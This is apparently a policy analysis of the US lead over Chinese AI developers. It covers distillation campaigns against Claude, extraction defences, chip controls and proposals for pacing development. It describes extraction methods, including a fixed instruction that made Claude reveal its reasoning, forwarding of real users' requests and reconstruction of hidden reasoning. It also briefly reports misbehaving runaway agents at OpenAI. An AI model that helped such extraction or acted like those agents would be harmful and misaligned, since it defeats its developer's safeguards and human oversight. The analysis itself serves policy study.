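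The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because a student model can learn the method as well as the result. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Those grades can be the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A stronger model can also invent the thousands of practice tasks this kind of training needs.

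Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, since a developer needs advanced chips to distil at scale. This is true of the training, but the chips that serve Claude generate the answers the developer trains on. A Chinese developer that distils an American model is in effect using American compute to produce its training data.

### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic has given three sets of figures on the distillation of Claude. In a February post, it accused three companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 accounts. In June, it told senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas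 chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September figures for each company.

| Disclosed | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before the disclosure |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Before the disclosure |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before the disclosure |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June |
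| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. The September figures in the table come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, but DeepSeek's July campaign averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, several times the company's entire February total.

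The methods also became more elaborate. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 in ten days, and presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's. DeepSeek picked out requests that reached it through other companies' programming tools and forwarded those. Forwarding gave Moonshot and DeepSeek real users' problems along with strong answers to them. Anyone who judged Kimi through Moonshot's own service that summer may therefore have been partly judging Claude, though testers who ran the downloaded model themselves avoided this problem.

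Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's answers and also used Claude to build its internal training systems and study model designs, so Alibaba was using an American model for some of its research.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. Its evidence for who ran the campaigns, such as network addresses and account details that matched senior staff, is hard for outsiders to check. But others have made similar accusations. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before the September disclosure, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, also notes disclosures by OpenAI and Google.

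The Chinese response has been that distillation is normal. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tian Feng calls it a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused three months after the article. He is right that distillation is widely used, but this doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts.

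### How many months does distillation recover?

The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried but doesn't measure how much its model improved. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert calls the likely effect of the February campaigns "very mixed". He thinks most distillation is fairly benign work, such as cleaning up existing data. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it.

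In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho collects several experiments that give a rough idea of the benefit. In one, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on two mathematics tests (AIME and the easier MATH) and a science test (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
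| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The benefit of distillation depends heavily on which skill a developer wants to copy. A model with a twenty-fifth of its teacher's active parameters keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but it does poorly on AIME and is not far above guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. Ho calculates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute (the compute for the first and largest stage of training) on GPQA, and hundreds of times or more on MATH.

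Broader sets of tests suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Ho treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho concludes that distillation probably reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

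The Institute for Progress's fourfold estimate, which also draws on the R1 experiments, is consistent with this. At the same growth rate, Chinese developers would recover about three months if the saving were twofold and more than eight if it were sixfold. ChinaTalk says other estimates are similar to the institute's but vary a good deal. A range of three to eight months is therefore a safer estimate of what distillation recovers than 6.5 months.

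Distillation also has limits that these comparisons don't reflect. A distilled model may do better on tests than in ordinary use. Models still need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so a developer that copies answers has to build much of the training system itself. American companies can also withhold their strongest models from general release. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that all seven developers targeted models on general release, and none targeted Mythos.

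### Can American developers stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Defences can at least divert attackers to older models. Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced publicly available model, but found it too well protected and turned to Opus 4.6.

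A 99% cut in data might still leave a developer with enough for distillation. Ho estimates that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its 13 million exchanges. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, it collected more than a trillion tokens. One per cent of that would be about 12 billion, three times what the R1 distillation needed. Harder skills may require more data than R1's did, and answers are less useful without the reasoning. Even so, the benefit would probably fall by much less than the amount of data.

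Developers also have ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary of the reasoning, and that other models become much better when trained on these reconstructions. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

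Coding ability is especially hard to protect. When Claude works on a program, its actions, such as editing a file or running a test, usually take place on the customer's computer. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning but has to show the actions. A Chinese developer can copy them, run the code to see whether it works, and continue training with its own reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign focused on this kind of work, as did much of Alibaba's. That may be why Chinese models are closest to American ones in common programming tasks.

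*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for several government agencies and Congress to help the companies. A company acting alone can ban a reseller's account, but the reseller can open another with the same company or a competitor. Anthropic already shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud providers.

### Other ways to benefit from a leader

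ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. Besides distilling American models, a follower can read the leader's publications, hire its staff or steal its secrets, including the finished model.

A developer that is behind can also wait for prices to fall. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and for environments in which models practise tasks. Sellers often offer the same products more widely, and for much less, a few months later. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, one of two identical developers waits, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings elsewhere. The author therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

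Sometimes knowing that something works is enough to help other developers reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

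Ho doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy what they need from American work. American companies also get ideas from Chinese ones, particularly when Chinese companies publish their models.

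Still, drafting may help explain why the gap hasn't kept growing. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when the two sides have equally capable models. If that advantage lasted a year and the follower learned nothing from the leader, the gap would grow by nearly six months. Since 2023, the measured gap has instead gone up and down. Parrack's estimate depends on AI doing much of the research, though, so the speedup may have been smaller in the past.

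### Falling costs that everyone shares

Training costs fall for every developer, so cheap Chinese models don't prove a special Chinese talent for efficiency. Amodei calls an improvement that lowers these costs a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million to get a result that used to cost $10 million. He says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. His later guess of a factor of 4 a year also includes better hardware.

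Amodei used this trend to judge DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its V3 model for about $6 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model 9 to 12 months older, had cost a few tens of millions. According to the trend, an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by the time of V3. V3 was somewhat weaker, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower, or roughly $3 million to $6 million, would have been normal. DeepSeek's figure also covered only one training run, not the research behind it. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, but he accepted that V3 contained real innovations and that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected fall in cost.

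A decline that both countries share leaves the compute ratio unchanged but shortens the lead in months, because it raises the growth factor. At a compute ratio of 16 to 1, if faster shared progress raised growth from 13-fold to 30-fold a year, the lead would fall from 13 months to just under 10, but American models would be as far ahead in capability as before. This may partly explain why the gap has shrunk in months since 2024 but not in test scores.

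An advantage that only Chinese developers had would change the ratio itself. If they got e times as much out of each chip, R in the formula would become R ÷ e. Starting from a ratio of 16 to 1, a fourfold advantage would halve the lead, which is the effect the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. A twofold gain from distillation and a twofold gain from better engineering would together have the same effect.

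### Does scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

A company with few chips may be more likely to find efficient methods. It has to save compute, and it can take more risks with new ideas because its failed experiments are smaller. A company about to spend billions on a training run has good reason to use proven methods. The best-known examples of efficient methods come from DeepSeek. It found a way to compress the memory a model keeps of the text it is processing. It also developed a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute because it compares several answers to the same question instead of using a second model to judge them.

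Models from 2026 give this view some support. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At thirteenfold annual growth, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be about 11 months behind, but CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only six months behind. To be that close, Z.ai would have needed to get at least 2.8 times as much from its compute as the formula assumes. Anthropic's count of Z.ai's exchanges covers June and July, and GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so most of those exchanges came too late to help it. DeepSeek V4 Pro also came out before the large July campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

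This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out copying. The American agencies say both companies had mined American models since 2024, and Z.ai could have used data from campaigns that Anthropic missed. Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of efficiency. According to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says Moonshot trained it with banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American developers. If so, training K3 took more compute and more help than it seemed. K3 also uses many tokens, which makes it less efficient to run.

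Ho thinks rich developers are more likely to find new methods. Most of a developer's compute goes into experiments, and researchers often need large ones to learn whether an idea still works at scale. American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

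ChinaTalk accepts Ho's argument and adds that Chinese innovations also help American developers. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, its advantage lasts only until a competitor adopts them. To stay more efficient, Chinese developers would have to find new methods faster than American companies could copy them. That could happen for a few months at a time, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that has lasted since 2023. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

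China could still have a modest advantage in efficiency. If it does, distillation explains less of the missing lead, and blocking distillation would add fewer months to the US lead than the Institute for Progress expects.

### Why better methods help both leaders and followers

Suppose an American developer has 16 units of compute and a Chinese developer has one, and both learn a method that doubles what each unit can do. The Chinese developer can now build a model that used to take two units, which gives it a capability that already exists. The American developer can build a model that would have taken 32 units, which nobody has built before. The ratio between them is still 16 to 1.

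Chip controls therefore delay a given capability rather than block it permanently, and the delay depends on how fast the compute needed for that capability falls. MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the data are combined. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in about 11 months without adding any chips.

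If its compute also grew a little over threefold a year, it would need only eight months. That is within the measured range even at 16 to 1 with no separate allowance for distillation. But distillation may explain part of the fall in required compute, since developers who train on a stronger model's answers need less compute to match it. MIRI's rates are also several times faster than Amodei's fourfold rate, so the evidence on this point is far from settled.

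Better methods may also favour the leader more than this example suggests. Ho points out that some innovations, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute as training runs get larger. If a new method doubled the follower's effective compute but quadrupled the leader's, the ratio would rise from 16:1 to 32:1. At thirteenfold growth, that would add about three months to the lead.

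## If American developers slowed down, how much of the lead would they lose?

The United States could lose anywhere from a few days of its lead in models to all of it, depending on what slows down. The table lists the main options, roughly from the smallest loss to the largest. The estimates are based on effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, the rate used above to convert compute into months. Where the loss is a range of months, the higher figure applies if Chinese developers keep their current speed, and the lower figure applies if they slow to half of it.

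| Slowdown | Cost in lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 1% to 2% to training costs | 1 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next | About 5 days per model |
| A six-week delay to a training run | Up to six weeks |
| Six more months before each release | None in the best models, 3 to 6 months in released ones |
| Half the compute for new capabilities | At least 3 months |
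| A six-month halt to training | 3 to 6 months |
| 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research | At least 7 months |

### Rules and short waits

The 1% to 2% figure comes from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. He estimated that the tests would cost about $25 million. Training the model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for requirements likely to come later, such as outside audits.

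The American advantage would then fall from 10 to about 9.8, a loss of three days at thirteenfold growth, or three to six days by Alexander's own method of converting compute into time. He also considers a case in which his estimate is off by a factor of ten and ten such rules follow. Together, those rules would double the cost of training and use up about three months of the lead, so many small burdens could matter.

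Some rules might lengthen the lead instead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a stolen model could let a Chinese developer close the whole gap at once.

Anthropic has gone further than these laws require. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

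A developer that waits to use a new model loses less time than it waits, because its researchers still have the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days without it would set the developer back about five days, and 90 days would set it back a month. The developer loses time again with each new model it delays, and it loses more as models do more of the research. If only one company waits, the United States may lose none of its lead, because another American developer can stay at the frontier in the meantime.

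### Halving the compute

A developer that moves half of its capability compute to safety research falls about three months behind its old path. The delay was a full year in the earlier example of a developer whose compute doubles every year, because that example left out better methods. The three-month estimate assumes that compute grows and methods improve quickly. If effective compute grew only 3.2-fold a year, the slow end of Alexander's rule, halving the compute would put the developer seven months behind, which is about the whole lead.

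Three months is also a minimum, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. By Parrack's estimate of how compute affects research speed, explained below, halving a developer's compute slows its research by about 30%. If better methods account for a little over half of all progress, the developer loses roughly another two months for every year the cut lasts.

### Stopping for six months

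Suppose American developers stop training new models when the best Chinese model is seven months behind. Chinese developers then work towards a level that no longer moves, so

lead left = lead at the start − length of the halt × Chinese speed,

where a speed of 1 is their usual rate of progress. At full speed they make up six of the seven months and the United States keeps one. At half speed they make up three and it keeps four.

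| Lead at the start | Left after six months, full Chinese speed | Left after six months, half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 1 month |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |

The nine-month row corresponds to the wider gap that Tom's Hardware projected. For a given lead, how much a halt would lose depends on how fast Chinese developers progress. If they sped up by a sixth, a six-month halt would use up a seven-month lead.

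American developers have little reason to slow down by choice. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* calls a slowdown confined to American companies "a unilateral handicap". China would have little reason to join one, because it is adding electricity much faster than the United States and would be accepting a limit just as that advantage begins to matter.

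If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they would have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, since much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Making four to eight months of progress in a year would mean that Chinese developers were moving at one third to two thirds of their usual speed.

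ChinaTalk's estimate that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without drafting leads to a similar result. If the help from American work shrinks during a halt in proportion to the remaining gap, a Chinese developer would need 13 to 14 months to catch up instead of seven. At about half speed, a six-month halt would leave the United States about four months ahead. If drafting is worth only three months, catching up would take ten months, and the United States would keep a lead of just under three months after the same halt.

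Both estimates depend on the same uncertain judgement about how much Chinese developers gain from American work. Half speed is a reasonable central guess for Chinese progress, but a government that must keep its lead should plan for faster progress than that.

### Are Chinese developers already slowing down?

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

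This looks like half speed, but it is weak evidence for the whole country. It comes from unnamed people close to two companies, and Moonshot depends on foreign data centres more than most. A longer interval between releases also may not mean slower progress if each release is a bigger step than before. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, although Tencent too has said its model training will slow. The American lead is measured against the best Chinese model, so one well-supplied developer could keep the gap small even if the others fell behind.

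How much of the lead an American halt would lose depends on why Chinese developers slow down, as well as by how much. If they slow to half speed because the halt leaves them less to copy, the halt reduces the lead by three months, from seven to four. If export controls slow them to half speed, the halt can't be credited with the slowdown, because it would have happened anyway. The lead would have grown to ten months without the halt, so the four months that remain are six fewer than the US would otherwise have had.

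### Holding models back before release

ChinaTalk examines how Chinese developers would respond to two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the United States restricts its developers, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. The article predicts that this would give up "a chunk of the US lead" but not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so developers can give up a large share of their chips and lose comparatively little capability.

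In the other scenario, developers keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before release. The article expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. If drafting gains Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold their models for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China, and do so more safely than many people think.

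Slower American releases may do little to hold back Chinese developers in the first months, because they can keep copying what the Americans have already released. A Chinese developer that starts seven months behind still has seven months of released American work to copy. The argument that slower releases would delay Chinese progress is stronger over several years, because if every American model appears six months later than it otherwise would, developers who depend on those models will tend to reach the same capabilities later too.

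A lack of new American models to distill would probably also delay Chinese developers' updates between flagship models before it delayed the flagships themselves. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation hurt post-training first, and so delay these updates. The large training runs behind the flagships depend more on chips.

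A training halt and a release delay both keep new American models from Chinese developers, but only the halt also stops American developers from training them. The next table compares six months of each. It starts from a US lead of seven months in released models, or nine months with the two that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models.

| After six months | Lead in released models | Lead in the best models |
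|---|---|---|
| Training halt | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Release delay | 1 to 4 months | 9 to 12 months |

After a halt, the best released American model is also the best in existence, so a Chinese developer can reach the frontier by copying it. After a release delay, the best American models are still unreleased, so copying can only bring the developer to a point well short of the frontier. The released American models would be better under a halt than under a delay, because companies would use the halt to release what they had finished. If they held back their newest models during a halt instead, Chinese developers would have less to copy, but the companies would also have less to sell.

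mtslive made much the same case for delays in August and called it speculation. The post asks for a statistic that nobody publishes, namely how much of each foreign model's ability derives from public American models. That number would settle most of the disagreement over Chinese speed.

Delays cost developers revenue that they could spend on chips to maintain their lead. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it. If every American company delayed its releases equally, American rivals would not shorten this period, but Chinese rivals might. If Chinese developers kept their speed, customers would wait only about one month, instead of seven, for a Chinese model as good as the newest American one.

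ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers. However, The Brussels Times reports that American models now handle about 30% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, down from about 70% a year ago. Chinese models are far cheaper, so their share of spending is much smaller than their share of the text.

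### Four ways to pace American developers

The AI Futures Project has worked out what American pacing rules might say. It proposes four, from the easiest to introduce to the hardest.

One way to slow down is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would only need to check that no chips were training new models. Companies could still prepare data for later and find cheaper ways to run existing models, so progress would not stop entirely.

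A less complete version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for new capabilities. The government would make companies publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, to keep them from disguising capability work as safety work. The project assumes that safety work would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would.

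This is much closer to a pause than to halving the compute. If a developer now spends half its compute on new capabilities, dropping to an effective 10% is a fivefold cut, equivalent to losing seven and a half months of growth at a rate of thirteenfold a year. That would erase the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They could also read the published research, and American companies would be selling more of the model answers used for distillation. The project proposes such strict limits mainly for when AI can fully automate software engineering, and suggests trying a safety share of 5% to 20% before then.

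Another rule would let American companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Chinese developers could still use their newest models, but the best of those are about nine months behind the best American ones, counting unreleased models, so researchers in both countries would have roughly equal AI tools. American researchers would keep their advantage in chips but lose the one in software. The rule would slow American research only a little while AI contributes little to it, and more as AI contributes more. The project considers this an advantage, since the rule slows development most when progress is fastest and most dangerous.

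The project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. A company could move fast if its methods were safe but would have to stop if it was careless. How much of the lead American developers would lose depends on the maximum, which the project would raise if China sped up. The rule requires assessors who can withstand pressure from companies and the government, and it would take longer to prepare than the other rules.

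Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks pacing is generally better than pausing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing a speed, faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot keep up. He considers it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position. In theory, a year at half speed loses the same six months of the lead as a six-month halt, but it gives a government twice as long to see how Chinese developers respond and to change course.

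Leicht also warns that nobody has agreed what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring. IFP likewise calls the term vague and says any decision to slow AI "should not be taken lightly", though it supports some preparation now.

### Matching China's pace with fewer chips

Parrack thinks the United States has a large enough lead to allow pacing, because its main advantage is in compute, where it is years ahead, while its models are only a few months ahead. As AI systems take over more research, developers can use compute to run AI researchers as well as experiments. But research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that a leading American developer's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese rival makes its research only about 1.9 times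 as fast.

By those two numbers, each doubling of compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast. The American developer could therefore match its rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute and have 71% left for safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests spending twice as much compute on research as the Chinese rival. That would take 57% of the American developer's compute and keep its research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, so its lead would still grow if the rival learned nothing from it.

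The calculation is helpful, but it treats compute only as a source of research speed. More compute also improves a model directly by allowing a larger training run. If an American developer could train its next model with only as much compute as its rival, only its better methods would keep it ahead. By the formula, giving up a 3.5-fold advantage would shorten the lead by nearly six months.

Drafting, in which Chinese developers copy American advances, would make the lead shrink faster during a slowdown. Faster American research should have widened the gap by nearly six months a year, but drafting may have cancelled that gain. If it has, and it continued at the same rate, an American developer that only matched Chinese research speed would lose nearly six months of its lead each year. A seven-month lead would then last about 15 months, or longer if slower American progress left less to copy.

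Parrack also argues that slowing down would lose little of the lead because rushing causes setbacks of its own. OpenAI's runaway agents have led to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such accidents, it might lose no time at all. This is possible. The incidents show that accidents cause delays, but nobody has shown that a slower developer would have fewer of them.

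The stronger reason is theft. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a Chinese developer might get the best American model soon after it is finished. The lead would then be worth very little. The AI Futures Project makes the same point and concludes that slowing capabilities progress while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States further ahead once AI surpasses human abilities.

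Even if models in the two countries became equally good, Parrack expects the United States to run far more of them. If the United States had 90 units of compute and China had 10, and each used five for research, the United States would have 85 left for other uses, 17 times as many as China. If three American companies each used five units for research, the ratio would be 15 to 1. The United States could then run several AI systems to defend against every Chinese one that attacked. Having more systems would help less if one side's systems could find weaknesses that the other side's could not.

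### What if China pools its chips?

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. In the earlier example of pooling, the leading American developer's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.4 times, and by Parrack's estimate its research would be only about 1.2 times as fast as China's.

In 2025, CSIS thought China already had enough chips to match the largest American training clusters, which then had about 100,000. It expected a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if growth continued, which would make pooling chips more necessary and more difficult.

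An American limit need not be permanent. If China pooled its chips in one national project, Washington could raise the limit on research compute or let American companies combine their efforts. Pooling would also have a downside for China, because a national project that took chips from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai might put them out of business. According to Mint, these companies make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Pooling is still a serious danger for any plan that leaves the American developer only slightly ahead in compute.

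### What if the controls fail?

The second objection is that China might obtain many more chips while the United States was holding back. At thirteenfold growth, doubling Chinese compute would shorten the lead by about three months, as much as halving American compute would. If both happened, the United States would lose six and a half months, nearly its entire lead.

Chinese access to American chips got worse in late 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The six months in the title refer to compute. At thirteenfold annual growth, losing a third of training compute sets models back about two months, though a developer that depends on renting would lose much more.

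The new rule on rented chips helps only if the Commerce Department enforces it. The same Mint article says enforcement is uncertain because, a week after the rule appeared, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. It adds that middlemen might rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, and that Beijing could let in a large stock of H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong.

Parrack's idea of limiting American research compute to a multiple of China's offers some protection, because the limit would rise if China got more chips. But the government would have to know how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's earlier count is so uncertain that a limit meant to be twice China's total could actually be three times that total or only 1.2 times.

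### Could the United States regain a lost lead?

The third objection is that the United States might misjudge its position and fall behind. It would have to decide in advance how small a lead it could accept, and nobody seems to have a number. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

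Companies would regain part of the lead fairly soon after a halt, because they could keep buying chips while they were not training. If American compute grows a little over threefold a year, it would grow 1.8-fold during a six-month halt. Once training resumed, the extra chips would make up for almost three of the six lost months. They would not make up for the rest, because that progress would have come from research that nobody did. Companies would also have to finish new training runs before they benefited from the chips, and stay profitable enough to keep buying them.

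If the two countries were level and American research ran 1.9 times as fast, American developers would need about 15 months to regain a seven-month lead, even if Chinese developers copied nothing. The US lead in chipmaking would probably last that long, since China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The same article reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that works, the chipmaking lead will protect the American lead in models less than it does now.

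China might also find it harder to overtake than to catch up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden his AI researchers to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thinks copying Claude lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard "to truly surpass". Another report says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If he is right about copying, Chinese developers would slow down as they caught up, and an American mistake would be more likely to result in parity than in a large Chinese lead. American developers could then learn from Chinese models, at least while Chinese companies kept publishing them.

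American developers could probably regain a lead lost in 2026, but recursive self-improvement might prevent them from regaining one lost after AI had taken over most research. Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes that American and Chinese models are equally capable. If Chinese models became better at AI research than American ones, they would offset some of the American advantage in chips, and could offset more of it with each new model.

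The lead is also too small for the slowdown some researchers want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the United States could take alone. He would immediately pause AI research and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

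## When would the time be worth most?

A month of lead is probably worth most once AI systems do a large share of AI research, because far more progress, and perhaps far more safety work, would then happen each month. But the United States might lose its lead before then, or its institutions might move too slowly to use the time. The expected acceleration is therefore a reason to save the lead for the fast period, but also a reason to slow down before that period starts.

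### How faster research changes a seven-month lead

A lead in months measures time, and the progress it covers depends on how fast developers are moving:

progress covered = months of lead × speed of progress,

where a speed of 1 is today's rate. If AI made progress four times as fast, a seven-month lead would cover 28 months of progress at today's rate, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

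Faster research alone would have a smaller effect than this, because new chips would still arrive at the old rate. Suppose better methods account for a fourfold gain in the thirteenfold yearly growth of effective compute, and more chips account for the rest. If developers found better methods four times as quickly, overall progress would be about 2.6 times as fast, and a seven-month lead would cover 18 months of progress at the old rate.

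The lead could also get shorter if both countries' developers sped up on the same day, for instance because Chinese developers had stolen the American models that do the research. Chinese developers would still have to make up what used to be seven months of progress, but at four times the speed, that would take only 1.75 months. If each country's developers instead speed up when their own models become good enough to do research, Chinese developers reach that point seven months after the Americans and stay seven months behind.

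The table shows how much safety work the United States could do if it halted for as long as its lead allowed and Chinese developers kept going at full speed. The last two columns are in months of work at today's pace.

| When the US halts | Length of halt | Safety work, if AI makes it four times as fast | Safety work, if it stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before research speeds up | 7 months | 7 | 7 |
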